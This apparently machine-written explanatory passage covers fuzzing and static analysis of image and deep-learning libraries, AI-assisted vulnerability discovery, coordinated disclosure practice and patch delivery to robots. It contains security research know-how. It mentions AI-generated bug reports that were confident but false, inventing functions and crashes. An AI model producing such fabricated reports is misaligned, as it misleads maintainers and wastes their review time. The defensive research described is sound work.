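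The team can reduce this risk by turning the reason for the decision into an automatic test. If the robot is safe because its OpenCV has no JPEG 2000 reader, this Python test should pass on every new software image:

```python
import os
import cv2

sample = "tests/sample.jp2"
assert os.path.exists(sample)
assert not cv2.haveImageReader(sample)
```

The sample has to be a valid JPEG 2000 image. `haveImageReader` also returns false when the file is missing, so without the first `assert`, the test could pass just because the file isn't there.

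## Testing libraries for unknown flaws

A vulnerability database can only list flaws that someone has found and reported. To find new ones, developers often use fuzzing, which runs code on huge numbers of generated inputs and records those that make it crash or hang.

### How a fuzzer works

Most modern fuzzers are guided by coverage, a record of which parts of the code have run. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop. The fuzzer takes an input from a queue, changes some bytes and runs the program. If the program takes a branch it has never taken before, the fuzzer adds the changed input to the queue. This way, the fuzzer can get past one check after another without knowing the file format.

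The fuzzer produces only bytes, so developers write a harness, a short function that passes those bytes to the library. This one tests OpenCV's image decoders with the fuzzer libFuzzer:

```cpp
#include <cstdint>
#include <vector>
#include <opencv2/imgcodecs.hpp>

extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    std::vector<uint8_t> file(data, data + size);
    try {
        cv::Mat image = cv::imdecode(file, cv::IMREAD_UNCHANGED);
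    } catch (const cv::Exception &) {
        // OpenCV rejected the file in a controlled way.
    }
    return 0;
}
```

Developers need to compile OpenCV itself, as well as the harness, with coverage recording and AddressSanitizer. Otherwise the fuzzer gets no guidance from OpenCV's code, and a small stray write may go unnoticed.

### Nearly valid files and valid tensors

A decoder rejects random bytes almost immediately, so fuzzing it requires files that are nearly valid. Developers usually start the fuzzer with a few small, correct files in each format. PNG files also contain a checksum for each block of data, and libpng normally rejects a block if the fuzzer has changed a byte in it. A test harness can turn off libpng's checksum checks. The test is still realistic because an attacker can give a malicious file correct checksums.

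The tensors passed to a TensorFlow or PyTorch operation must have compatible types and shapes. Otherwise, the operation returns an error before it reaches the code worth testing. A test generator should therefore produce valid types and shapes with unusual values.

Qin and colleagues' tool, FlashFuzz, turns any sequence of bytes into a tensor. In one example, the first byte is 19. FlashFuzz divides it by 12, the number of data types it supports, and the remainder of 7 selects 32-bit floating-point numbers. The next bytes give the tensor two dimensions and a shape of 3 by 4, and 48 more bytes fill its 12 values. If the fuzzer changes the first byte to 20, the type becomes 8-bit integers and the values need only 12 bytes.

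Some operations have further rules. A convolution, for example, slides a small filter across an image, and the two must have matching channel counts, so the harness copies the count from one to the other. Qin and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, use the libraries' documentation to write harnesses for 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions.

### IvySyn, from kernel to Python program

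Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *IvySyn*, start from the kernels, the C and C++ functions that do an operation's actual work. Kernels declare the types of their arguments, which Python functions usually don't, so their tool can choose suitable values without an expert's help. It works in six steps:

1. IvySyn finds the kernels in the source code. PyTorch lists them in one file, and TensorFlow's share a common parent class.
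2. It renames each kernel and puts a wrapper function in its place.
3. It runs the library's own tests. When a test reaches a wrapper, fuzzing begins, with the rest of the program already set up correctly.
4. The wrapper calls the kernel with many combinations of values. These include huge positive and negative numbers, empty lists, tensors with a zero in their shape, and the test's original arguments in a different order.
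5. IvySyn logs the number of each combination, so the last number in the log identifies the input that caused a crash. A separate program restarts the test until it finds no more crashes.
6. IvySyn translates the crashing input into Python, looks up the Python function that leads to the kernel, and writes a short program that calls it. It then runs this program to see whether the crash happens again.

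A flaw in a kernel may not be reachable from Python, because a Python function may reject the input first. A Python program that reproduces the crash shows that the flaw is reachable, and gives the library's developers something they can run.

IvySyn fuzzed 1,159 kernels in TensorFlow 2.6 and PyTorch 1.11 and found crashes in 184. For 135 of these (73%), it produced a Python program that reproduced the crash. Most of the failed attempts were in PyTorch, where 31 of the crashing kernels had no matching Python function. The libraries' developers fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities and assigned 39 CVE numbers. Nearly all 39 were probably for TensorFlow, since PyTorch had only one CVE record in early 2023. This supports the view that TensorFlow's high CVE count partly reflected research effort.

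IvySyn outperformed Atheris, a coverage-guided fuzzer that Google uses on TensorFlow, without using coverage itself. On 591 kernels that both tools could test, IvySyn found 105 crashes over five runs. Atheris found 56, or 82 when the researchers gave it IvySyn's information about types. However, the researchers had chosen IvySyn's test values after studying about 240 earlier TensorFlow vulnerabilities and some PyTorch bug reports, which they acknowledge may favour these two libraries.

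### Comparing one framework with another

IvySyn can't detect when an operation returns a wrong number but doesn't crash. In *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs*, Deng, Meng and colleagues (2023) search for such errors by running equivalent operations from different frameworks on the same input and comparing the results. Their tool, TensorScope, finds these equivalent operations in model converters, which translate a model from one framework's format to another's.

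TensorScope also works out which inputs each framework accepts. For one operation, it found that PyTorch allowed at most four dimensions, while TensorFlow had no limit. Inputs that both accept can reach deeper code in each framework, and inputs that only one accepts are likely to reveal a difference between them.

The researchers tested 1,658 operations in six frameworks and found 257 bugs, 177 of them crashes and 80 inconsistent results. Eight received CVE numbers. The total can't be compared directly with IvySyn's, because 123 of the crashes were in MindSpore and PaddlePaddle, which IvySyn did not test.

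One of the bugs could reduce a robot's accuracy without causing a crash. A converter from TensorFlow to ONNX, the format that Autoware uses, chose the wrong number type for some operations. Converting the image classifier MobileNet lowered its accuracy on 50,000 test images from 72.3% to 68.8%. A team can catch such errors by running the same test images through the model before and after conversion.

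Differential testing compares two implementations, so it misses mistakes they share. A popular version compares a library's CPU and GPU results, but it can miss many bugs. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) took 50 of the discrepancies it had found between frameworks and replayed them on both CPU and GPU, and none produced a difference between the two. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found 31 PyTorch bugs that caused no crash, and a CPU–GPU comparison would have missed 96% of them. About three quarters of the bugs had been in PyTorch for over three years.

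### Framework fuzzers of 2025 and 2026

Many newer fuzzers use language models. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FUEL, in which one model summarises the results of earlier tests and another writes new ones. TransFuzz, from Zhang and colleagues, takes the pattern of an old bug and writes a test for a similar function. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) presents Centaur, in which a language model learns the rules for valid inputs and a solver then generates inputs that follow them. More than 98% of the inputs Centaur generated were valid.

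XAMT (Duan and colleagues) extends the cross-framework approach to seven libraries. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on memory errors in GPU code.

| Tool | Bugs reported | Confirmed by developers | Fixed | CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUEL | 104 | 93 | 53 | 14 |
| FlashFuzz | 47 | 41 | 8 | not given |
| Centaur | 26 | 18 | 1 | not given |
| GPU-Fuzz | 13 | 12 | 1 | not given |
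| TransFuzz | 79 | not given | not given | 12 |
| XAMT | 72 | 25 | 23 | not given |

FUEL has the strongest record in fixes and CVE numbers, although the tools ran for different lengths of time on different versions. GPU-Fuzz may be more relevant to vehicles, because their neural networks usually run on GPUs. It starts from the formulas that determine valid inputs. For a convolution, the height of the output is

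H_out = ⌊(H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S⌋ + 1

where P is the padding around the image, K the filter size, D the spacing between the filter's elements and S the step size. An input height of 128 with P = 1, K = 5, D = 1 and S = 1 gives an output height of 126. A solver finds values that satisfy such formulas, and GPU-Fuzz then excludes those values so that the solver has to find different ones.

Five of its 13 bugs corrupted or misread GPU memory without a crash or an error message. The researchers noticed them only because they ran every test under compute-sanitizer, NVIDIA's memory checker for GPU code. AddressSanitizer does not check code that runs on the GPU. If a fuzzer finds no crashes in GPU operations, developers should therefore repeat the run under a GPU memory checker before trusting the result.

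### Five static analysis tools and 410 known flaws

Static analysis tools look for mistakes without running the code. In *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues tested five of these tools on 410 known flaws in TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and Mlpack. They ran each tool on the files that developers later repaired and checked whether its warnings matched the repairs.

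| Tool | Method | Flaws found | Share of 410 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawfinder | searches for names of risky functions | 5 | 1.2% |
| RATS | searches for names of risky functions | 3 | 0.7% |
| Cppcheck | analyses the structure of the code | 0 | 0% |
| Infer | follows data between functions | 0 | 0% |
| Clang static analyzer | follows data between functions | 0 | 0% |

These counts come from the study's list of individual detections. Two flaws appear to be listed under both Flawfinder and RATS, leaving six distinct flaws, or 1.5% of the 410. The study gives totals of four and five, and reports five out of 410 as 0.01% instead of 1.2%. Its detection rates of 4.95% for Flawfinder and 3.07% for RATS also don't match its list.

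One of Flawfinder's five detections looks like a coincidence. The tool warned about `StrCat` in TensorFlow, apparently because the name resembles C's risky `strcat` function. TensorFlow's `StrCat` allocates its own memory and doesn't carry the same risk. The actual flaw was that the same line set the stack size too small.

The tools did badly partly because the typical flaw in these libraries is a missing check on a tensor that comes from Python. A tool would have to follow the tensor into the C++ code and recognise TensorFlow's own checking commands to detect it. The test was also harsh, since the 410 "vulnerabilities" include ordinary defects and performance problems, and the researchers had limited some tools to security warnings. Static analysis can still be useful. For example, CodeQL found the integer overflows that Autoware's developers fixed. But a clean report from one of these five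 tools is very weak evidence that a machine-learning library is safe.

### What AI systems found in 2026

Language models can also look for flaws by reading source code. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found hundreds of serious flaws in open-source software. One of them could make CGIF, a library that creates GIF images, write past the end of a buffer. Claude proved this flaw was real by producing a working example.

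CGIF's maintainer confirmed this flaw by fixing it in version 0.5.1. Joe (2026) identified the exact change in a message to a public security mailing list. He also found a fix for another flaw Claude had discovered, in the PDF and PostScript software Ghostscript, but no release included that fix as of 20 February. Neither flaw had a CVE number at that point, so a scanner that relied on CVE records would have missed both.

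Most of the other findings are harder to assess. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, Anthropic's staff checked each one in a virtual machine. That is useful, but it doesn't replace confirmation by the maintainers, and the total doesn't show how many were in image or machine-learning libraries. A robotics team should treat the unnamed findings as possible flaws.

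The best-confirmed AI-assisted findings of 2026 in machine-learning libraries are 12 flaws that TransFuzz found, which have CVE numbers, and 18 bugs that Centaur found, which developers confirmed. Centaur also found eight possible bugs that are still unconfirmed.

Anthropic later tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on finding unknown flaws. A model may reproduce a known flaw from its training data, so Anthropic considers unknown flaws a better test of a model's ability. The company first released the model to selected industry partners and open-source developers to give them time to secure important software.

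### When a crash is a security flaw

Christou and colleagues also examined what their 135 reproducible crashes could lead to. They used AddressSanitizer to find the causes of the ones involving invalid memory access.

| Cause of the crash | Number | Likely worst result |
|---|---|---|
| failed internal check | 56 | the program stops |
| arithmetic error, such as division by zero | 20 | the program stops |
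| use of an empty (null) pointer | 28 | the program stops |
| read from a wrong address | 22 | the program reveals data from memory |
| write to a wrong address | 5 | the attacker changes data or runs code |
| GPU error that AddressSanitizer could not analyse | 4 | unknown |

At least 27 of the crashes (20%) could therefore do more than stop the program. The 104 in the first three rows are less serious for most software, but any that outside data can trigger could stop a vehicle's perception process. Libraries' policies on such crashes also vary. TensorFlow's developers assigned 22 CVE numbers to failed internal checks that IvySyn triggered.

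Developers first need to group crashes by cause. GPU-Fuzz recorded an average of 106 failures per four-hour test of PyTorch, but the whole study found only 13 distinct new bugs. Developers can usually find most duplicates by comparing stack traces, which list the functions that were running at the time of each crash.

The next step is to reproduce the crash in an ordinary release through a function that other programs can call. Qin and colleagues reported a bug only if they could trigger it from Python. PyTorch's developers rejected four of their reports because the behaviour matched the documentation or the difference between CPU and GPU was acceptable. But an input that breaks the documented rules can still reveal a vulnerability if the library corrupts memory instead of returning an error.

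The last step is to check reachability in a real product, which a robot's developers can do but a library's developers usually can't.

### What coverage figures show

Developers often express coverage as the percentage of a program's lines or branches that tests run. It is most useful for finding code the tests missed. According to FOSS Force's *Open source speeds up application development*, Google used language models to write new harnesses for 272 open-source projects. These reached 370,000 more lines of code and found 26 vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL that may have been there for about 20 years.

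High coverage is weak evidence that code is safe, because a test can run a flawed line without triggering the flaw. Loading any ordinary photo runs the line that multiplies the image's width, height and bytes per pixel, but the multiplication overflows only for certain sizes. The CGIF flaw is also hard for coverage-guided fuzzers to find because triggering it requires a particular choice of branches, Anthropic explained in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026).

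Deng and colleagues measured how far coverage and bug counts can diverge. They tested 880 TensorFlow and PyTorch operations for six hours with four versions of TensorScope.

| Version of TensorScope | Lines covered | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| basic | 87,170 | 20 |
| corrects inputs using error messages | 110,428 | 25 |
| tries a wider range of values | 91,896 | 38 |
| does both | 115,589 | 43 |

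Correcting the inputs raised coverage by 27% but found only 5 more bugs, while trying a wider range of values raised coverage by 5% and found 18 more.

Coverage percentages from different studies are rarely comparable, because researchers count different code. Qin and colleagues, for example, counted only branches in the kernels. For a robotics team, the detailed coverage report is more useful than the overall percentage. If the report shows that the JPEG 2000 decoder never ran, the team probably forgot to give the fuzzer a JPEG 2000 file to start from.

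## Reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it

Suppose a robot maker's fuzzer finds that a crafted file makes an image library's decoder write outside its buffer. The robot maker can patch its own copy, but other products that use the library will keep the flaw at least until the library's maintainers fix it. If the robot maker describes the flaw in a public bug report, attackers can read about it as soon as the maintainers can.

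In *coordinated disclosure*, the usual process, the finder reports the flaw privately, the maintainers prepare a fix, and they publish the details on an agreed date. The period of secrecy before that date is called an *embargo*. ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard, covers how suppliers should receive reports and publish advisories. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center, also covers the finder's role and what to do when the process fails.

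### The steps

1. Reproduce the flaw in the library's newest release, without the robot's own code around it.
2. Find the project that owns the faulty code and read its security policy, which is usually in a file called `SECURITY.md`.
3. Report the flaw through the private channel named in the policy. For projects on GitHub, this is often a form under the repository's "Security" tab.
4. Agree on a publication date with the maintainers.
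5. Get a CVE number. The maintainers normally request one from a CVE Numbering Authority, which can reserve it while the details are still secret.
6. Publish the fixed release, the advisory and the CVE record together.

The first step, checking that a crash is a real vulnerability before reporting it, saves the maintainers the most work. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an automated bug-finding project that reproduces each crash both by replaying the input through the test harness and by calling the library's public functions. The project also compares the crash with the maintainers' threat model, which describes the attacks they intend to resist. In a campaign on 58 libraries, including libwebp, it reported 30 vulnerabilities and dropped 52 crashes without sending them to maintainers.

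Reporting a flaw privately reduces the chance that someone will exploit it before a patch is out, according to the *Security Policy* of libavif, a library for AVIF images.

Deadlines for publishing a flaw vary. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes 45 days after the first report, while Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, gives suppliers 90 days. A finder should propose a publication date in the first message, because it is much harder to introduce a deadline after weeks of silence.

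Reserving a CVE number early lets everyone use the same name for the flaw. According to GCVE, GitHub reserved the number for OpenCV's uninitialized-pointer flaw on 7 July 2025 and published the record ten days later.

### What to put in the report

Google asks for a proof of concept its engineers can build and run against a recent version, steps to reproduce the problem, a crash dump if there is one, and a realistic attack scenario. TensorFlow's maintainers also ask who could exploit the flaw, what they would gain, and whether anyone else already knows about it. The example below is for an invented library, framelib, with a flaw like the one in libheif.

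| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Title | framelib 2.3.1 writes outside a buffer when an image's planes differ in size |
| Versions tested | 2.3.1 and 2.3.0 have the flaw; 2.2.4 does not |
| Setup | Ubuntu 24.04, default build options plus AddressSanitizer |
| Steps | convert the attached 412-byte file to PNG with framelib's own command-line tool |
| Result | the attached AddressSanitizer report, which gives the line of code |
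| Cause | the encoder sizes its buffer from the main plane, then copies a larger alpha plane |
| Who could exploit it | anyone who can upload an image to a service that converts it |
| What they would gain | a crash and possibly memory corruption; code execution not demonstrated |
| Who knows | the finder and one robot maker |
| Proposed fix | compare the planes' dimensions before copying; patch and test attached |
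| Proposed date | 90 days from today, or earlier if the fix is ready |

The report to the maintainers should include the fact that nobody has demonstrated code execution. They have to check every claim, and an exaggerated one wastes their time and makes them doubt the rest.

TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* describes a test by the password-manager company 1Password in which 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the original flaw. Google's *From finding to fixing reducing maintainer burden with automated patches* describes a more careful approach, in which Google checks that each automated patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's other tests. During the trial phase, an engineer also reviews each patch. A finder can check a patch on a smaller scale by including a test that fails without the patch and passes with it.

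### A sample timeline

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The finder sends the report to framelib's maintainers and a short private notice to the robot's maker. |
| 3 | The maintainers confirm that they have received the report. |
| 14 | They reproduce the flaw and reserve a CVE number. |
| 21 | Everyone agrees to publish on day 60. |
| 35 | The maintainers finish a fix in a private copy of the code, and the finder tests it. |
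| 50 | They give the fix to a few makers whose products are most at risk. |
| 60 | They publish the new release, the source change, the advisory and the CVE record within the same hour. |

In practice, the first reply often takes longer. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduces the timeline for a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the flaw on 19 August 2026 and reported it on 24 August. PHP's security team took 28 days to acknowledge the report, even though the flaw let strangers run code on websites. The team released the fix on 21 October, 58 days after the report.

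### When the flaw turns up in a vehicle

Testing the newest release of the library usually shows who is responsible. If the newest release has the flaw, the library's maintainers need the report. If only older releases have it, a fix already exists and the vehicle's maker needs to install it. If no official release has it, the mistake is probably in the maker's own changes or in how its software calls the library.

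Some flaws involve two projects. OpenCV's JPEG 2000 flaw was partly in OpenJPEG, but the OpenJPEG record appeared on 5 August 2025, 19 days after OpenCV's (CERT.dk, 2025). In the meantime, anyone who read OpenCV's record could have looked for the same weakness in other programs that use OpenJPEG. Publishing both records on the same day avoids this.

Google's reward rules require finders to report a flaw in someone else's library to that library's owner first. Google asks them to wait at least 30 days after the upstream fix before reporting how the flaw affects its own code. This gives the library's maintainers time to respond, but it works badly for vehicles, because a maker that first heard of the flaw 30 days after a public fix would be a month behind any attacker who had read the fix. The finder should tell the vehicle's maker at the start, and tell the library's maintainers that the maker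 knows.

The two reports should contain different information. The library's maintainers need the crafted file and the crash report, but they don't need to know how someone could get that file into a particular car. The vehicle's maker needs that information to judge the danger, and may also have to notify a regulator.

When several suppliers' products have the same flaw, a coordinator can contact the suppliers and keep them to one disclosure date. The CERT Coordination Center and many national cybersecurity agencies do this. In the car industry, Auto-ISAC can help reach manufacturers and their suppliers.

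Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If every company independently had a 2% chance of leaking the details, the chance that at least one of 20 companies would leak them is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

With five companies it is about 10%. The real probabilities are unknown, but the calculation shows why maintainers often tell only the makers with the most to lose and let everyone else find out on publication day. An SBOM helps maintainers choose whom to tell, because a maker that can show it ships the affected version has a good case for early notice.

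### When nobody replies

The finder should first check that the report went to the right place. Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* reproduces a record of a flaw in the PyTorch code that loads one type of model file. According to the record, the finder told the project through a pull request (a proposed code change), and the project "has not reacted yet." But pull requests to PyTorch are public, and under PyTorch's policy, flaws should be reported privately through a GitHub form. The security team may not have reacted simply because it never saw the pull request.

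Maintainers may also be silent because they are overloaded, as the PHP case suggests. The finder can reasonably write again after two weeks through a second channel, such as an individual maintainer's email address. If the project has no private channel, the finder can open a public issue that asks for a security contact and gives no details of the flaw.

After about a month, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. A Linux distribution that ships the library may be able to reach the maintainers or prepare a patch itself. If none of this works, the finder has to weigh the risk of publishing against the risk of leaving users unaware. Trail of Bits published its YOLOv7 review after months without an answer, and VulDB published the openpilot record after reporting no response from the vendor.

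A finder who publishes a flaw before it is fixed should announce the date beforehand and explain how users can protect themselves, for example by building the library without the affected decoder. The finder seldom has a good reason to include a working exploit, especially one for a machine that could injure someone.

### What TensorFlow and PyTorch count as a vulnerability

Someone who follows every step can still have their report rejected, because each project decides which problems count as vulnerabilities. The table compares TensorFlow's policy as of June 2026 with PyTorch's *Security Policy* from version 2.6.0.

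| | TensorFlow | PyTorch 2.6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted models | same as running untrusted code; excluded | same |
| Saved weights | untrusted checkpoints excluded | recommends safetensors; calls `weights_only=True` "secure to our knowledge" |
| Input data | considers PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, RAW, RAW_PADDED, CSV and PROTO safe; other formats need a sandbox | no list of formats; users should check inputs and limit the model's permissions |
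| Functions that link several computers | for internal networks only | same |
| Where to report | Google's Bug Hunters form | private report on GitHub |
| Timing of fixes | generally batched into quarterly releases | "quickly", with no schedule |

TensorFlow's list of safe formats does not include JPEG. If a crafted JPEG corrupts memory when a program decodes it with TensorFlow, the project does not treat this as a TensorFlow vulnerability unless there was a reason to trust the file. If the flaw is in the underlying JPEG library, the finder can still report it to that library's maintainers.

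TensorFlow also sets strict conditions for reports of memory corruption in its operations. An attacker must be able to trigger the flaw through a harmless model of the kind that real products use, and the finder should demonstrate an exploit against a model published by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A robot maker whose network uses an unusual layer might find a real flaw but have no Alphabet model to demonstrate it on.

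PyTorch's policy is harder to interpret. It excludes every topic in its advice on safe use, which includes `weights_only=True`. Read literally, this means a way around that restriction would not count as a vulnerability, yet PyTorch published advisories for both failures of the restriction. People who report flaws can't rely on PyTorch to accept more than its policy requires, though, since it closed Cherny's size-mismatch report as out of scope.

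OpenCV took part in a three-week GitHub programme that gave maintainers money, training and guidance on handling vulnerability reports, and it turned on security scanning for its main repository. The repository's "Security" tab has the current instructions for reporting a flaw. OpenCV's task differs from that of the other two because an image is supposed to be data, so a memory error in an image decoder is hard to dismiss as misuse.

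### Why the exclusions exist, and who pays for them

TensorFlow's maintainers argue that models can do so much that anyone who loads a hostile one should assume it can run any code. By that reasoning, fixing a memory error in one operation would protect nobody, because the attacker could do the same damage through features that work as intended. They argue similarly about denial of service on shared servers, because a model can exhaust a computer's resources in many ways, and operators can limit requests and restart whatever breaks.

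Makers of downstream products can reply that they depend on some of the excluded uses. Many robot cameras send JPEG images, and a team that decodes them with TensorFlow would need a separate sandboxed process, which takes development work and may add delay to every frame. Restarting after a failure also suits a server better than a car, which needs its perception software every second. A flaw that a project refuses to recognise may never get a CVE number, in which case downstream scanners will not report it.

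The maintainers' argument is convincing for hostile models, but weaker for JPEG files, which contain no program. The list of safe formats is still useful, since a product's developers can use it to see where they need their own protection. If a library's maintainers reject a report because the use is unsupported, the product's maker has to solve the problem, for example by switching to another decoder. The maker can also publish an advisory for its own product to at least warn its customers.

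Some of TensorFlow's past advisories might not meet the current policy. At least three of the 20 flaws TensorFlow listed for 2023 were in operations used for training, and anyone reporting them now would struggle to show that a harmless model in a finished product could trigger them. According to the list, one team at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 found 15 of the 20, which supports the view that research effort drove TensorFlow's CVE totals.

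### Too many reports in 2026

AI tools have made vulnerability reports easy to produce, but an experienced person still has to check each one. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70, according to an article from the project in Infosecurity Magazine. Over 12 months it received just over 400 vulnerability reports and published 43 CVE records, roughly one for every ten reports. The reports that didn't lead to a record took about as much expert attention as those that did, and sometimes more, because proving that nobody can exploit a flaw can be harder than confirming that someone can.

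If a report takes four hours on average, 70 reports take 280 hours, almost a month of full-time work for two people. Four hours may be too low an estimate, since Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report to curl, the file-transfer tool he leads, takes hours to days. He also quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

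curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg describes the reports that led to this decision as polite, confident and false, with invented functions and crashes that never happened. Reports later returned in large numbers, but most were now technically sound. The remaining problems were duplicates from people running the same tools, and genuine bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Removing the money probably discouraged some of the worst reports, though AI tools also improved during those months, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

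Stenberg's list of affected projects includes libtiff, which reads TIFF images, and GStreamer, a video framework common in robotics. Programmes that serve many projects have had trouble too. SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws in widely used open-source software, paused new submissions.

Even after a valid report, the flaw remains until someone writes the fix. Six weeks after Anthropic and its partners began using Claude Mythos to search open-source software, they had 23,019 findings, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. Reviewers had confirmed more than 1,500 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched almost 100 of them.

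### What Google's pause means for TensorFlow

Google's reward programme for its open-source software stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026. Google explained that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

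Google had already tightened the programme before the October pause, which covers every tier of projects. *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) reports that in March, Google began requiring anyone who reported memory corruption in the two highest tiers to reproduce the flaw with one of the project's existing fuzzing harnesses or point to a fix that the maintainers had already accepted. In April, Google stopped giving rewards or credit for product flaws in the two lower tiers.

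The pause almost certainly applies to TensorFlow, although Google's announcement does not mention it. TensorFlow's advisory list credits this reward programme for at least three earlier findings, and a memory error in an operation counts as what Google calls a product vulnerability. The pause does not affect reports from before 1 October. Google still accepts reports about how its software is built and distributed, such as a leaked password that would let someone publish a fake TensorFlow package.

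Some private routes may still be open despite the pause. TensorFlow's policy sends finders to a form that Google also lists, along with security@google.com, as a company-wide security contact. Google has advised finders who are unsure where a report belongs to choose its main reward programme. A finder with a serious TensorFlow flaw can therefore use the form or the address, explain that the open-source programme is closed, and ask for the report to go to TensorFlow's maintainers. It is unclear how quickly anyone would respond, so setting a firm date and contacting a coordinator early are more important than before.

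Google also suggests its Patch Rewards Program, which pays $100 to $15,000 for improvements that stay in a project for at least a month. The program suits general hardening, such as adding missing shape checks. It is a poor substitute for privately reporting a serious flaw, because attackers can use a patch in a public repository to find the flaw.

### Whether embargoes still work

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Critics argue that attackers are now much less likely to remain unaware of it, because AI can find the same flaw independently or work it out from a small public clue.

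Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw how quickly attackers might exploit a clue about a flaw. In his account, quoted by Willison (2026), a website was receiving requests that tried to reach files outside its public folder within about ten minutes of developers sharing a security patch for discussion. Automated scanners send such requests to many websites anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that someone had read the patch. His stronger evidence, reported in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), is that his own AI agents found the exploit when he told them only roughly what it was about.

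People can also spot such clues without AI. Jericho (2026) recounts in *vulnerability embargos are dead* how a researcher noticed a public change to the Linux kernel that fixed a flaw still under embargo, and published his own account of the flaw. Open-source projects are especially exposed to this because they normally develop fixes in public.

Duplicate reports are evidence that different people find the same flaws independently. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar. If several people find and report a flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker could find it too.

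Jeremy Stanley, who handles security reports for open-source projects, considered the replies to this argument in a mailing-list discussion in April. One was that public AI services are slow and expensive, so only someone with enough time and money could use them to find a flaw. He planned to keep telling his colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes, and he wanted them to be careful with shared AI services when writing embargoed fixes and advisories. The cost argument will weaken as AI gets cheaper, and most attackers can already afford a $315 scan.

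Another reply is that a known flaw doesn't always lead to a successful attack. Stenberg told Reuters that AI tends to find exotic bugs that are hard to exploit. The evidence from the PHP flaw was mixed. Attackers tried aggressively to exploit it, and some website operators took their sites offline because they feared they couldn't update in time. A day after publication, the security company Hunt.io thought the criminals it tracked still had no working tool, while the head of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, had heard of some successful break-ins.

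The evidence against long embargoes and against publishing fixes before a release is stronger than the evidence against embargoes in general. An attacker with no clues has to search the whole library, but once a fix is public, they need to study only a few changed lines. Maintainers can prepare the fix privately and publish it in a finished release, which removes the gap between fix and release that Madhavapeddy and Jericho describe. They can also release it sooner, as Madhavapeddy recommends, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

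Fast disclosure helps website operators more than robot makers. An operator can update a web server within hours, but a robot maker may need weeks to test a new image library and install it on every machine. In the sample timeline, the selected makers get the fix ten days before everyone else. Without the embargo, they would lose those ten days, and attackers could start work on the flaw immediately.

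## Getting a fix into machines already in use

A robot keeps a flaw until someone updates its software, however quickly the library's maintainers publish a fix. The fix usually passes through several companies first. A Linux distribution or chip maker adds it to its packages, the supplier of the robot's computer merges those packages with its drivers, and the robot's manufacturer tests the result and sends out an update.

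### How a fix reaches a Jetson board

Many robots and drones run on Jetson, NVIDIA's range of small computers with a built-in GPU. Their software kit, JetPack, includes NVIDIA's own version of Linux. CVE-2026-24148, a flaw in this software, affects the Xavier and Orin series. NVIDIA reserved the number on 21 January 2026 and published the record 69 days later, on 31 March (GCVE, *CVE-2026-24148*, 2026). It released its security bulletin the same day and directed customers to updates on its package server and download page (NVIDIA, 2026).

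In the older Jetson Linux 35 branch, the first release without the flaw is 35.6.4. NIST's *CVE-2026-24148* records in its change history that NVIDIA added this version range on 17 June, 78 days after the bulletin. Until then, a scanner that relied on that field would have had nothing to match. The older branch matters because Xavier boards can't run JetPack 6 or later, so their owners depend on NVIDIA to keep fixing JetPack 5.

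The next stage depends on how the robot's maker builds its software. NVIDIA's *JetPack releases with Security Fixes*, which covers two earlier Jetson flaws, gives customers a choice between running `apt upgrade` on a developer kit and compiling the kernel, the core of the operating system, from the corrected source code. A product with its own circuit board and camera drivers often needs the second method, so its maker has to merge the fix into its own code, then build and test the result. NVIDIA's dates only go up to the fix's release, and robot makers rarely publish their own.

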